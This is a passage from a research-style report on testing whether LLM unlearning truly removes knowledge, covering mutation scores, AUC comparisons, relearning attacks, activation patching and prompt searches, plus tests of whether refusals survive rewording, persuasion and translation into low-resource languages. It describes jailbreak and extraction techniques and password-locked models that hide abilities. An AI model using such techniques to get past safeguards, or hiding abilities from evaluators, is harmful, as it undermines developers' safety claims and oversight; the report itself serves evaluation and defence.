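Researchers studying hidden abilities have also trained password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, and models that keep a secret that other researchers try to extract. Both could serve as hard cases. No ordinary rewording will contain the password, so a suite can detect the hidden ability only if the lock is imperfect. If most of a tester's mutants were of this type, even a suite that catches every realistic leak would have a low mutation score.

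### Equivalent mutants

In ordinary software, no general procedure can decide whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program. Here, a mutant is equivalent if it holds no more of the planted fact than the clean model does. This can happen because training never planted the fact or unlearning removed it.

The tester can detect failed planting by asking the model for the fact before hiding it. But a model that has learned a fact from running text may still be unable to answer a question about it, so the tester should also check whether the model can complete the original sentence.

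Successful removal is harder to establish because the suite itself is meant to test for it, so the tester needs evidence from outside the suite. One option is relearning on retained facts, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments, to see whether the planted fact comes back. If it does, the mutant was not equivalent. Otherwise, the fact may be gone or just well hidden, and the tester can report the mutation score both with and without such mutants. This uncertainty doesn't arise when an output filter or a penalty hides the fact, because the tester can switch it off and confirm that the fact is still there.

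A tester must not classify a mutant as equivalent just because the suite failed to detect it. That would remove the suite's failures from the calculation and push the score toward 100 percent.

### A worked mutation score

Suppose a tester makes 60 mutants, 15 for each hiding place, and finds that 6 are equivalent to the clean model. Two of the six never learned the fact from running text, and unlearning really removed it from the other four. All the numbers in this example are invented.

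| Hiding place | Non-equivalent mutants | Detected by direct questions | Detected after adding paraphrases and translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| Running text | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Trained refusal | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| Unlearning | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 54 | 27 | 45 |

Direct questions detect 27 of 54 mutants, for a mutation score of 50 percent. Adding paraphrases and translations raises the score to 83 percent (45 of 54). Counting the equivalent mutants would have lowered the scores to 45 and 75 percent.

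Six of the nine survivors contain the fact but refuse to state it, so more translations would help little. The tester should try unrelated worked examples next.

The tester also runs the full suite on 30 clean models, all retain-only models trained with different random seeds. The suite flags 2 of them, a false alarm rate of 7 percent. This check is needed because a suite that flagged every model would have a perfect mutation score. With so few models, the mutation score and the false alarm rate are both rough. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 71 to 91 percent for the mutation score and about 1 to 22 percent for the false alarm rate.

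At these rates, about 17 of 100 models with hidden knowledge would pass the full suite, along with 93 of 100 clean models. A tester who considered both possibilities equally likely beforehand should therefore still see about a 15 percent chance that a passing model holds the knowledge (17 / 110). With direct questions alone and the same false alarm rate, the chance would be 35 percent (50 / 143).

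These figures apply to real models only if those models hide knowledge in the same ways as the mutants and in similar proportions. The choice of 15 mutants for each hiding place was arbitrary. If the developer used refusal training, the 60 percent score for refusals (9 of 15) is more relevant, and the tester should report it separately.

### Choosing and reusing mutants

Testers can make the mutants more realistic by copying failures that researchers have already found, much as DeepCrime copies real programming mistakes. Good templates include the Hindi model that gave a fact in Devanagari but not in Latin script, and the RMU models that leaked most in Russian.

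A planted fact is easier to detect if it appeared hundreds of times in training than if it appeared twice. A tester could borrow DeepCrime's search and vary the number of appearances from, say, 1 to 64. If the suite detects the fact only when it appeared at least 32 times, the suite may miss facts that were rare in the training data.

A tester who keeps adding questions until the suite detects every mutant may also end up with a suite that works only on those mutants. Riccio and colleagues examined this problem in image models using DeepMetis, their tool for generating test images that the original networks handle correctly and the mutants get wrong. They left out one mutant at a time, generated images using only the others, and ran the enlarged test set on the mutant they had left out. It detected that mutant 82 percent of the time on average. The result is encouraging, but it comes from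 a digit classifier and a model that estimates where an eye is looking. For unlearning, a tester could choose the questions without using any mutants that hide knowledge in one particular way, such as behind refusals, and then try the suite on those mutants.

The computing time is manageable for small models. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) reports a turnaround of 15 minutes for TOFU experiments on a 1-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the 60 mutants and 30 clean models would take roughly a day on one graphics processor. Training 20 copies of every mutant, as the statistical rule requires, would take more than twelve days. It seems better to train each mutant once and use the time to cover more facts and hiding places, since chance differences then partly average out over the whole set.

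The score may not carry over to another model, though. *What Are We Really Testing* notes that the same test suite can be adequate for one program and inadequate for another. For example, a larger model may transfer facts between languages more easily than a small one, which would make its language mutants easier to detect.

### The nearest existing experiments

Dorna and colleagues come closest to this procedure. Starting from the same small Llama model, they trained 30 models with the knowledge in TOFU's largest forget set and 30 without it. They then checked how well each of 12 measures distinguished the two groups, which they call the measure's faithfulness.

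Each model with the knowledge learned it from one of three versions of the data: TOFU's own questions and answers, the same questions with reworded answers, or biographies of TOFU's fictional authors. Each model without the knowledge learned from the retain set alone, the retain set plus the forget-set questions with wrong answers, or the retain set plus biographies of real celebrities. Dorna and colleagues trained a model on each version at each of five learning rates and saved it at two points, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 models per group.

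The wrong answers and celebrity biographies are good controls because, without them, a measure could separate the groups by detecting that a model had practiced TOFU's style of answer, whether or not it knew the facts.

Two papers repeat the experiment in other settings. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, used the same design with 20 measures, including their own Unlearning Depth Score, which is based on a model's internal activations. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, applied a similar design with 13 measures to models that take both images and text.

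All three papers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups completely. The table shows the AUC of some measures that use only a model's outputs.

| Measure | Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues (images and text) |
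|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference answer | 0.79 | 0.722 | 0.870 |
| Word overlap with a reworded reference answer | 0.89 | 0.832 | – |
| Word overlap when the reply starts with "Sure, here is the answer:" | 0.83 | 0.757 | – |
| Probability of the reference answer | 0.82 | 0.816 | 0.924 |
| Probability of a reworded reference answer | 0.71 | 0.707 | – |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.814 |

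The truth ratio is the probability of a correct answer divided by the combined probability of that answer and a similar wrong one. In the two text studies, it separated the groups better than any other measure that uses only outputs.

Rewording the reference answer improved word overlap and worsened probability in both the original study and the rerun. Because both papers define these measures by rewording the answer, the results are about scoring rather than the effect of paraphrasing questions. Dorna and colleagues mention paraphrased questions elsewhere in their paper.

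The known weaknesses of the two scoring methods plausibly explain this. A reworded reference gives models trained on wrong answers less credit for copying TOFU's sentence structure, but it also lowers the probability score of models that learned the fact in one particular sentence.

Starting the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:" is the only measure in the table that changes what the model receives. It raised the AUC for word overlap by about 0.04 in both text studies. None of these models had learned to refuse questions about the forget set, so there was little refusal for the added words to prevent. They might make a bigger difference with refusal mutants.

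In the image-and-text results, the tests had little knowledge to detect. Fill-in-the-blank questions had an AUC of only 0.626 and multiple-choice questions 0.604. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods on the same benchmark, the original model filled in 13.5 percent of the forget-set blanks correctly and the retain-only model 12.5 percent. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions about the same people, the retain-only model scored higher than the original, 40.4 percent to 27.3 percent. Trying questions on models with known contents is a simple way to find weak questions like these.

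The measure with the highest AUC in that study, 0.991, compares a model's scores with those of a retain-only model. This result gives some support for using a reference model, but the measure had a built-in advantage because some of the clean models were trained on the same data as the reference.

### How AUC differs from a mutation score

A mutation score requires a verdict on each model, and so a threshold. The AUC covers all possible thresholds at once, which makes it convenient for comparing measures but can give too favorable an impression of how a test will perform in use. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the tester sets the threshold so that 5 percent of clean models fail, the share of knowledgeable models detected is:

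detected = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.645)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An AUC of 0.79 then corresponds to a mutation score of 31 percent, 0.89 to 54 percent, and 0.95 to 75 percent. These conversions are rough because real scores won't follow normal distributions exactly, but they suggest that a measure with a good AUC could still miss half of the models that hold the facts.

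The AUC also combines all the models into one number, so it does not show whether a measure tends to miss one type of model. Ten of Dorna and colleagues' 30 models with the knowledge learned it from biographies, which makes them similar to the running-text mutants described above. A mutation score broken down by type would show whether a measure tends to miss those ten.

Small differences in AUC are also unreliable with groups of this size. If the 30 models in each group were independent, the 95 percent margin of error for an AUC of 0.79 would be about ±0.12. They are not fully independent, because each training run produced two of them. Comparisons between measures within a study are more reliable because all the measures scored the same models.

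### Why plain knowledge is easier to detect

Dorna and colleagues did not hide the knowledge, which is the most important difference from the proposed procedure. Their models learned the facts and never learned to withhold them, so a direct question usually brings them out. An unlearned model that still holds a fact has been trained to answer like a model without it. Measures that compare answers will tend to separate such models from clean ones less well, so the published AUCs probably overestimate how often these measures catch suppression.

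The three papers also tested unlearned models, but they could not use these models to calculate the AUC because nobody knows which of them still hold the facts. Instead, they checked whether a measure's favorable ratings were reliable. In one check, Dorna and colleagues took models that a measure had rated as unlearned and trained them, along with a retain-only model, for one pass through the forget set. If the unlearned model's score rises much more than the retain-only model's, the measure had probably missed some remaining knowledge. A result of 1 means that the unlearned model's score rose no more than the retain-only model's, and lower values mean that it rose more. Lee and colleagues used a stricter formula that also penalizes a smaller rise.

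| Measure | AUC, Dorna and colleagues | Relearning check, Dorna and colleagues | AUC, Lee and colleagues | Relearning check, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.947 | 0.234 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.722 | 0.203 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.707 | 0.899 |

The truth ratio was excellent at recognizing models that plainly knew the facts, but many models it rated as unlearned quickly recovered them. The probability of a reworded answer had the lowest AUC of Dorna and colleagues' 12 measures but the best result in the relearning check. This doesn't make it the best measure of suppression, because a measure that hardly responds to anything will also look stable. Dorna and colleagues point out that a constant score would be perfectly robust but useless. Still, the results suggest that a ranking of measures by how well they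 detect plain knowledge may not hold for hidden knowledge.

Lee and colleagues also tested their Unlearning Depth Score on models with known amounts of the knowledge, trained without 10, 50 or 100 percent of the forget set. The scores for the 1-billion-parameter models were 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000, and they increased in the same order at two larger model sizes. This usefully checks that the score responds to partial removal, although the remaining knowledge was not hidden in these models either.

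The missing experiment would be fairly easy to add. Dorna and colleagues have released more than 450 models, including the 60 with known contents. A tester could take the 30 that hold the facts, train each to refuse questions about the forget set, and run the same measures again. After excluding any models that lost the facts during this training, the tester could compare the new AUCs with the old ones to see how much sensitivity each measure loses when a model holds the facts but refuses to answer. Running a full set of reworded, translated and primed questions on the same models would produce the mutation score that unlearning research still lacks.

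## Comparison with adversarial evaluations of unlearning

The tests described so far use the same fixed list of questions for every model. Adversarial evaluations of unlearning go further by searching for prompts that bring out the removed fact, training the model a little more to see whether the fact returns, or examining the model's internal activations.

In 2024, Lynch and colleagues combined several of these approaches with translation and priming. None of the 17 earlier papers they surveyed had translated the questions or used jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get a model past its restrictions), and only one had tried further training. The Harry Potter model they tested scored 77 percent lower on Familiarity than the original. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian revealed little, but the original model also did badly in those languages. Two jailbreak prompts raised the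 score modestly, and training on 8,000 sentences from the books brought it close to the original's. Lynch and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. On easy two-choice questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original.

These results are hard to interpret because the only comparison was with the original model. The 8,000 sentences made up about a tenth of the series, enough to teach any model a good deal about it. A comparison with a model never trained on the books would have shown how much of the recovery was new learning. Much of the later work lacks this control too.

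| Evaluation | Access needed | What it can detect | Cost | Main sources of false alarms | Can others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformations | Answers; probabilities help | Facts the model gives in reply to the tested questions | Low | Lucky guesses, bad paraphrases, judge errors | Yes, with the same questions and settings |
| Prompt search | Answers, sometimes probabilities | Facts that only unusual prompts bring out | Up to thousands of prompts per fact | Prompts that supply the answer; judge errors that the search finds | Partly, because chance affects the search |
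| Relearning | Weights, or a service that lets customers train the model | Facts that return after brief training | A short training run and a retest for each model | Training data that teaches the facts or makes them easier to guess | Yes, with the same weights, data and training settings |
| Inspection of activations | Weights; often the original and retain-only models too | Facts that the activations still carry | Minutes for patching a small model, more for trained probes | Probes that learn the facts themselves | Yes, with the same weights and code |

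### Prompts refined by search

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for adversarial prompts with two extra language models. One writes many versions of a prompt, and the other scores the tested model's answers for how much of the removed fact they reveal. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts, generates new versions of them, and repeats this for up to five rounds. One question can take 4,220 prompts, so TOFU's 400 forget-set questions can take about 1.7 million.

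The table shows the percentage of the 400 facts that each unlearned model revealed. For the middle column, Rybak and colleagues used attack prompts without refining them and sampled 1,000 answers per question.

| Unlearning method | Plain question | 1,000 samples, no refinement | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 |
| Negative preference optimization | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
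| IdkDPO | 0.00 | 4.75 | 22.00 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.50 |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 |

The search had up to four times as many attempts as the unrefined prompts, which probably explains part of its advantage. The extra attempts are unlikely to explain the result for IdkDPO, which trains a model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. For that model, increasing the samples from 500 to 1,000 raised the rate only from 4.50 to 4.75 percent.

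A more serious problem is that the prompt writer has access to the removed answer. It can put a hint or even the answer itself into the prompt, and if the model repeats it, the judge may count that as a leak. The search also favors any prompt that gets a high score, even when the score results from a mistake by the judge. With 4,220 attempts per fact, even rare errors could produce many false leaks, as with repeated sampling. GradDiff's 8.25 percent suggests that such errors are very rare, at least for the kind of answers that model gives.

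For multiple-choice questions, the search is designed to raise the probability of the correct letter. On 100 WMDP biology questions, it raised the score of a model trained to say "I don't know" from 32 to 93 percent. But a search given the target letter might be able to steer a model toward any letter. A tester could check this by running the same search with a wrong option as the target. If it succeeds about as often, the original result is weak evidence that the model still holds the knowledge. A tester could also run the search on a retain-only model. Rybak and colleagues' main results include neither check.

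Gupta and colleagues used a similar search on the four unlearned models from their translation test. They asked each model the same 40 questions in eight kinds of English prompt, including role-play, claims of authority and requests to complete a text, and revised the prompts that failed. The success rate in the table is the share of answers that the judge counted as leaks, averaged over the eight kinds.

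| Model | Forget Quality | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimization | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

AltPO trains the model to prefer a plausible alternative to the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues call the model in the last row the "unprotected base model", which presumably means the TOFU-trained model before unlearning. They conclude that a high Forget Quality can create a false sense of security.

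Forget Quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a retain-only model. A value near 1 means the test found no difference, which is easier to achieve with 40 questions than with 400. Gupta and colleagues use a retain-only model only for this test. They did not run one through the attacks, so nobody can calculate how much of the original model's advantage over such a model remains after unlearning. If a retain-only model had a success rate of 10 percent, the model unlearned with negative preference optimization would have kept (72.8 − 10) / (87.5 − 10) = 81 percent of that advantage, compared with 47 percent if the retain-only rate were 60 percent.

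A rate as high as 60 percent is possible because the judge was lenient and some answers are easy to guess, such as the paper's main example of a leak, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. But other answers are hard to explain as guesses. The AltPO model reproduced the full sentence saying that this author had won the Prix Goncourt, and the model with negative preference optimization reproduced a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. The prompts contained neither answer, so some of the knowledge must have survived.

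Scores for the same question and kind of prompt also correlated only weakly between methods, from −0.02 to 0.29. This suggests that a few easily guessed questions did not cause most of the leaks. If they had, the methods should have leaked on the same questions. But a noisy judge could also produce such low correlations.

It is also unclear how much the adversarial prompts contributed to the leaks. The mildest kind only asks for a full factual answer, and it succeeded 77.5 to 82.5 percent of the time, more often than the average for three of the four methods. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the judge finds a leak when the models answer TOFU's plain questions. If that rate is also near 80 percent, the contrast with Forget Quality comes mainly from using a different measure. Under this judge, though, the unlearned models still behaved much like the model before unlearning.

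### Relearning

Brief further training can restore knowledge that a prompt doesn't bring out. Feng and colleagues describe a case from earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, in which unlearning with RMU lowered a Zephyr model's score on WMDP biology from 64.4 percent to 29.9 percent. Training the unlearned model on just five samples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4 percent, a gain of about 400 correct answers. Five samples can hardly have taught the model that much biology, so nearly all of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

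Relearning is weaker evidence when the training data might teach the model something about the forget set. In Feng and colleagues' experiment with Phi-1.5, training on some TOFU authors improved the model's answers about others it had never seen. A tester who trained an unlearned model on retained authors could mistake such an improvement for the return of removed knowledge.

A direct test for this is to give a retain-only model the same training. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) did so on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It measured extraction strength, roughly the share of an answer that a model completes word for word once it has the beginning. The table gives averages over the three sizes of forget set.

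| Model | Before | After training on retained data | After training on retained and forget-set data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

Training on retained data left the retain-only model's score unchanged but roughly quadrupled the RMU model's. In the last column, the training data included the removed facts, but the retain-only model learned almost nothing from this short training, so the RMU model's score of 0.742 can't come mostly from new learning.

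These results are compatible with Feng and colleagues' experiment. Phi-1.5 had seen none of TOFU, so training on any retained author could teach it the patterns that TOFU's authors share, whereas a retain-only model has already learned them. Multiple-choice answers are also easier to guess from patterns than an answer's exact wording. The risk of a false alarm is therefore highest when the relearning data is new to the model and the test is multiple choice.

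The effect of training on retained data varied with model size. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised the RMU score only from 0.054 to 0.123 and the negative preference optimization score from 0.082 to 0.108. When the training data also included the forget set, the RMU score reached 0.755. A tester who used only retained data might have concluded that little knowledge was left.

A small recovery can have other causes too. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning on 11 Llama models tested with WMDP. The RMU model's accuracy rose by 27 percentage points. Models with severe general damage recovered little because they had lost the ability to answer. Accuracy also barely rose in models that unlearning had hardly changed, since they had lost little. A tester therefore needs to check a model's general abilities and its score before relearning to judge whether a small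 recovery is a sign that unlearning worked.

Training on unrelated text is unlikely to teach the model the removed facts but may also fail to revive them. It sometimes does revive them, though. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark unrelated to the unlearning method of the same name, cites WMDP models that regained biology knowledge after training on general-purpose text. Training on part of the forget set is a stronger test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) follows a design by Deeb and Roger, in which the tester trains on 80 percent of the forget set and tests on the other 20 percent. For TOFU, it would be best to split the questions by author, because one answer about an author can make another easier to guess. The 2026 paper also reports the highest accuracy reached at any point during training. Chance fluctuations inflate this figure, so a retain-only model should be trained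 and scored the same way.

Relearning doesn't always succeed. Singh and colleagues took an unlearned model that had answered none of 20 questions about the Salem witch trials and trained it on some of the missing facts. It recovered little beyond those facts. By contrast, models unlearned with a version of negative preference optimization designed to resist relearning revealed up to 58 percent of the forgotten facts after further training.

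Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer samples when the training data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. After relearning, models regained the original model's accuracy when the researchers scored the most probable answer letter. When they scored the probability of each option's text, models unlearned with negative preference optimization did not show the same recovery. A tester should choose the data, number of training steps and scoring method in advance, and publish them so that others can repeat the test.

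### Examining the activations

A model can produce clean answers even if its activations still carry the removed fact. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning*, explain how. Their paper shares only its main title with the study of inferred facts discussed earlier. A language model's last step turns an activation vector R into a score for every token:

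scores = WR + b

The model then converts the scores to probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. If moving R in some direction raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. Information stored along that direction is present in the activations but has no effect on the next word. Hidden knowledge is therefore possible, but finding out whether a particular model has it takes an experiment.

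Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder on each layer's activations to generate the removed answers. They trained on 80 percent of the forget-set questions and tested on the rest. On TOFU, news articles and WMDP biology, the decoders recovered information that the models' normal answers did not reveal. One question was what year a friend had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models gave wrong years, but a decoder reading an earlier layer produced the correct answer, 2005, for all three.

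Some of what the decoders recover may not be removed knowledge. The couple entered a civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that had never read the article could still connect them with that year. The decoders were also trained on most of the forget set and could have learned some of the patterns themselves. The main experiments don't include a model trained only on the retain set, which would show how much a decoder can recover from the activations of a model that never learned the facts.

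The Unlearning Depth Score, developed by Lee and colleagues, avoids training a decoder and includes a retain-only model from the start. It uses activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another and measures how the second model's predictions change. For each forget-set question, the steps are:

1. Give the original model the question and the correct answer, and record the log-probability it assigns to the words that state the fact.
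2. Run the retain-only model on the same text. Copy its activations from one layer into the original model, at the positions where the model predicts those words, and let the original model's later layers finish the computation. Record how far the log-probability falls, and repeat this for every layer.
3. Keep only the layers where it falls by more than 0.05. At these layers, the original model has information that the retain-only model lacks.
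4. Repeat step 2 with activations from the unlearned model.
5. Compare the two falls at each layer and combine the results into a score.

If the fall is dR with the retain-only model's activations and dU with the unlearned model's, the score is:

score = Σ dR × clip(dU / dR, 0, 1) / Σ dR

The sums run over the layers kept in step 3, and "clip" limits each ratio to between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the unlearned model's activations are as uninformative as the retain-only model's, and 0 means the fact is intact. The table shows five layers of a model unlearned with IdkDPO, for an author whose genre is historical fiction.

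| Layer | dR | dU | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

These five layers give 0.862 / 4.249 = 0.20, and all the relevant layers give 0.209, so most of the fact is still there. The logit lens, a simpler method that converts each layer's activations directly into words, gave this example an erasure score of 0.801. Lee and colleagues explain the difference by a shift in how the unlearned model represents the fact. The original model's later layers can decode the shifted activations, but the logit lens can't.

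Layer 15 is the last layer of this model, so patching there is nearly the same as reading the unlearned model's own predictions. Patching in the retain-only model's activations divided the average probability of each token by about 5.5, while patching in the unlearned model's divided it by only about 1.5. A tester who gave the model the start of the correct answer and measured the probability of "historical fiction" would probably have found this leak without patching. Examining activations is more useful for facts that don't visibly affect the predictions.

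The score was the best of Lee and colleagues' 20 measures at separating models with known contents (AUC 0.971), and the best threshold was 0.77. Lee and colleagues used other measures to choose the best version of each of eight unlearning methods, and only two of those versions scored above 0.77. One model trained to answer "I don't know" averaged 0.076. It scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and other kinds of answer, so training it to refuse had hardly affected most of the facts inside the model.

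Patching is fairly quick. On one graphics processor, it scored an unlearned model with 1 billion parameters in 19 seconds and one with 8 billion in about three minutes. Without a retain-only model, a tester can skip steps 2 and 3 and average dU over all layers. This average ranked 150 unlearned models almost identically to the full method (rank correlation 0.994), but it can't show how close any of them is to true absence of the knowledge.

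A high score can also be misleading. A badly damaged model can score 1 because its activations are useless for predicting anything, and clipping hides how far its raw score exceeds 1. Unlearning could also produce a high score by changing the activations so much that the original model can no longer decode them. Lee and colleagues tested the score only on TOFU, with short, clearly defined facts.

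Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, instead changed the unlearned model's activations while it answered. They first added random noise to the words in the question that name the removed subject, such as "Harry Potter", and calculated how this changed the activations. They then applied the difference as the model generated its answer. They wanted the model to treat the question as less sensitive, so that it would be more likely to answer.

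For 18 of the 34 unlearned models tested, at least one of four simple prompting methods, such as an instruction to obey or a few worked examples, scored higher than changing the model's activations. On the Harry Potter model, changing the activations raised the score from 0.568 to 0.650, while the instruction to obey raised it to 0.779.

Even the increases are weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The Harry Potter test had only 35 questions, chosen because the original and unlearned models differed on them. If the unlearned model had failed most of these, random changes in its answers would look like recovery. The word-overlap scoring is also unreliable. Before any audit, all 12 unlearned versions of one model scored higher than the original on the benchmark about famous people (0.695 to 0.774, compared with 0.629). Unlearning can't have added to the knowledge it was meant to remove, so the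 scores must partly reflect the style or length of the answers. The audit also included no retain-only model.

### What each result supports

Passing a transformation suite supports a claim about ordinary users. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) define the weakest reasonable threat as people who ask normal questions about the subject. Their definition excludes computer-optimized prompts, incoherent text, access to the model's internals and even other languages, so a suite with translations covers somewhat more. If the suite finds no excess leaks, the developer can say that people who ask in the tested ways are unlikely to get the facts much more often than they would from a retain-only model. Singh and colleagues' relearning experiments showed that the weights may still hold the facts even so.

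A successful prompt search shows that some prompt can produce the answer. This is a practical threat only if someone who didn't already know the answer could have found the prompt. A tester can check this by refining prompts on one set of facts and then trying them unchanged on another.

If relearning restores much more knowledge in the unlearned model than the same training teaches a retain-only model, the unlearned model's weights still held that knowledge. This result matters most when a developer publishes the weights or lets customers train the model, because users can then run the same kind of training. A low Unlearning Depth Score also shows that information remains, but it doesn't show that a user could extract it, because the test uses the original model to read it.

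These evaluations can disagree. Feng and colleagues treat training attacks as an upper limit on what other attacks can recover, because training attacks can change the weights directly. Rybak and colleagues found that relearning poorly predicted how much their prompt search would recover. These findings are compatible, since an upper limit may be far above what prompts achieve. A developer who offers only a chat service therefore learns more about its exposure from a prompt search with proper controls, while one who publishes the weights needs the relearning test. In either case, it makes sense to run the transformation suite first, because it takes few resources and a clear leak is enough to disprove the removal claim.

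## Comparison with tests of whether refusals hold

Researchers who test refusals also reword and translate requests, but they check a different claim. A developer who says that a model refuses to give dangerous instructions isn't saying that the model lacks the knowledge. The knowledge can stay in the weights as long as the model declines every version of the request. An unlearned model must lack the knowledge, but it can guess instead of declining, as a retain-only model would.

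The metamorphic relation for refusals is simple:

if the model declines q, it must decline t(q), for every transformation t that preserves the request's meaning

If a model declines the source request, showing that its refusal holds requires only that it also decline every rewording, but consistent responses are only part of what is needed to show that knowledge was removed. The refusal relation can also be tested without a retain-only model, because one harmful answer violates it regardless of how another model would have answered.

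### Harmful requests in many wordings

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, applied this relation to content moderation software, which filters out abuse, spam and pornography. They studied 2,000 real messages, including 121 that senders seemed to have altered to get past a filter, and derived 11 relations from them. Each requires the software to still classify a toxic message as toxic after it is altered. They altered only messages that the software had already caught, such as the 1,306 that Google's software caught out of 1,633 abusive messages. One kind of alteration never got a message through, while the other kinds got 19 to 84 percent of the altered messages through.

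They also retrained a classifier on 300 altered messages it had misclassified. Its error rates fell from between 12 and 81 percent to below 6 percent. But the retraining and the test used the same kinds of alteration, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new kind.

The language-model benchmark closest to metamorphic testing is *SORRY-Bench*, by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024). It has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories such as fraud and harassment. Each request also comes in 20 variations (six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five languages), which adds 8,800 prompts. Xie and colleagues ran the original requests on 56 models and the variations on eight. They measured the fulfillment rate, the share of responses that give substantial help with the request. The table shows this rate for four of the models and its change, in percentage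 points, with three of the variations.

| Model | Original requests | Technical terms | French | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +19 | +2 | +1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | +10 | +5 | +33 |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | +17 | +8 | +56 |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | +16 | +7 | −49 |

Xie and colleagues count any response without substantial help as a refusal, including nonsense, so a model can score as safer because it can't answer coherently. This may explain why Mistral, which they found struggles with Tamil, seems much safer in that language, fulfilling only 18 percent of requests. Most models also scored as safer on encoded requests because they replied with nonsense.

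The persuasion techniques often raised fulfillment the most, by up to 67 points. They add an argument for complying, so they are closer to priming than to rewording.

A successor, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, October 2026), starts from developers' own safety claims. The researchers found 56 in the published documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only 29 could be tested by prompting the model, and the *SORRY-Bench* requests they selected covered 17 of those. They call their method mutation testing, but they alter the requests and leave the models unchanged, so this report classes it as metamorphic testing.

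The researchers tested Claude and GPT-5.5 on 97 requests and on 1,836 altered versions of most of those requests. Claude declined 94 of the original requests and GPT-5.5 declined 93. Three judge models flagged 312 cases in which a model had declined the original but seemed to comply with an altered version. Three of the researchers checked these cases and confirmed only 19, or 6 percent. In most of the others, the alteration had changed the intent of the request, or the response didn't really help.

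The 19 cases contradicted six of the nine claims that Moshood and colleagues could test by looking for refusals. At least one of the six contradictions is debatable, because the developer made the claim about a question-answering test for social bias, and the prompts asked for something quite different. The researchers report "no counterexample observed" for the other three claims and don't treat them as verified. They read only the flagged cases, so they may have missed some real failures.

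In a sample of 150 altered requests, 89 percent had kept their harmful intent, compared with 28 percent of those flagged as failures. Models are more likely to answer a request that has become harmless, so faulty rewordings are more common among the apparent failures. An unlearning suite probably has a similar problem with questions that give away the answer, which could make up a large share of the apparent leaks even if they are rare in the suite.

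### Refusals in other languages

Small open models often decline a request in English but answer it in a language with little training text. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four of them on 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both declined all of the English prompts, but Llama declined only 7 percent of the Somali ones and Gemma declined 60 percent.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports a similar gap across several model families. On average, the models refused 88 percent of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text and 44 percent in those with little. In all 23 languages tested, the models' activations distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones well above chance. The models therefore seem to represent whether a request is harmful but often fail to refuse when it is.

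Some newer models are more consistent. GPT-5.4-mini declined at least 97 percent of 190 harmful requests in each of the nine language configurations tested in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), although the translated parts were in Spanish and Chinese, which both have plenty of training text.

Translated tests need a separate label for answers that show the model didn't understand the question. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models*, translated 30 harmful questions into 74 languages and labeled each answer "safe", "jailbreak" or "invalid". An invalid answer is off topic or shows that the model didn't understand the question. Harmful answers averaged 1 percent in the four safest languages and 28 percent in the four least safe.

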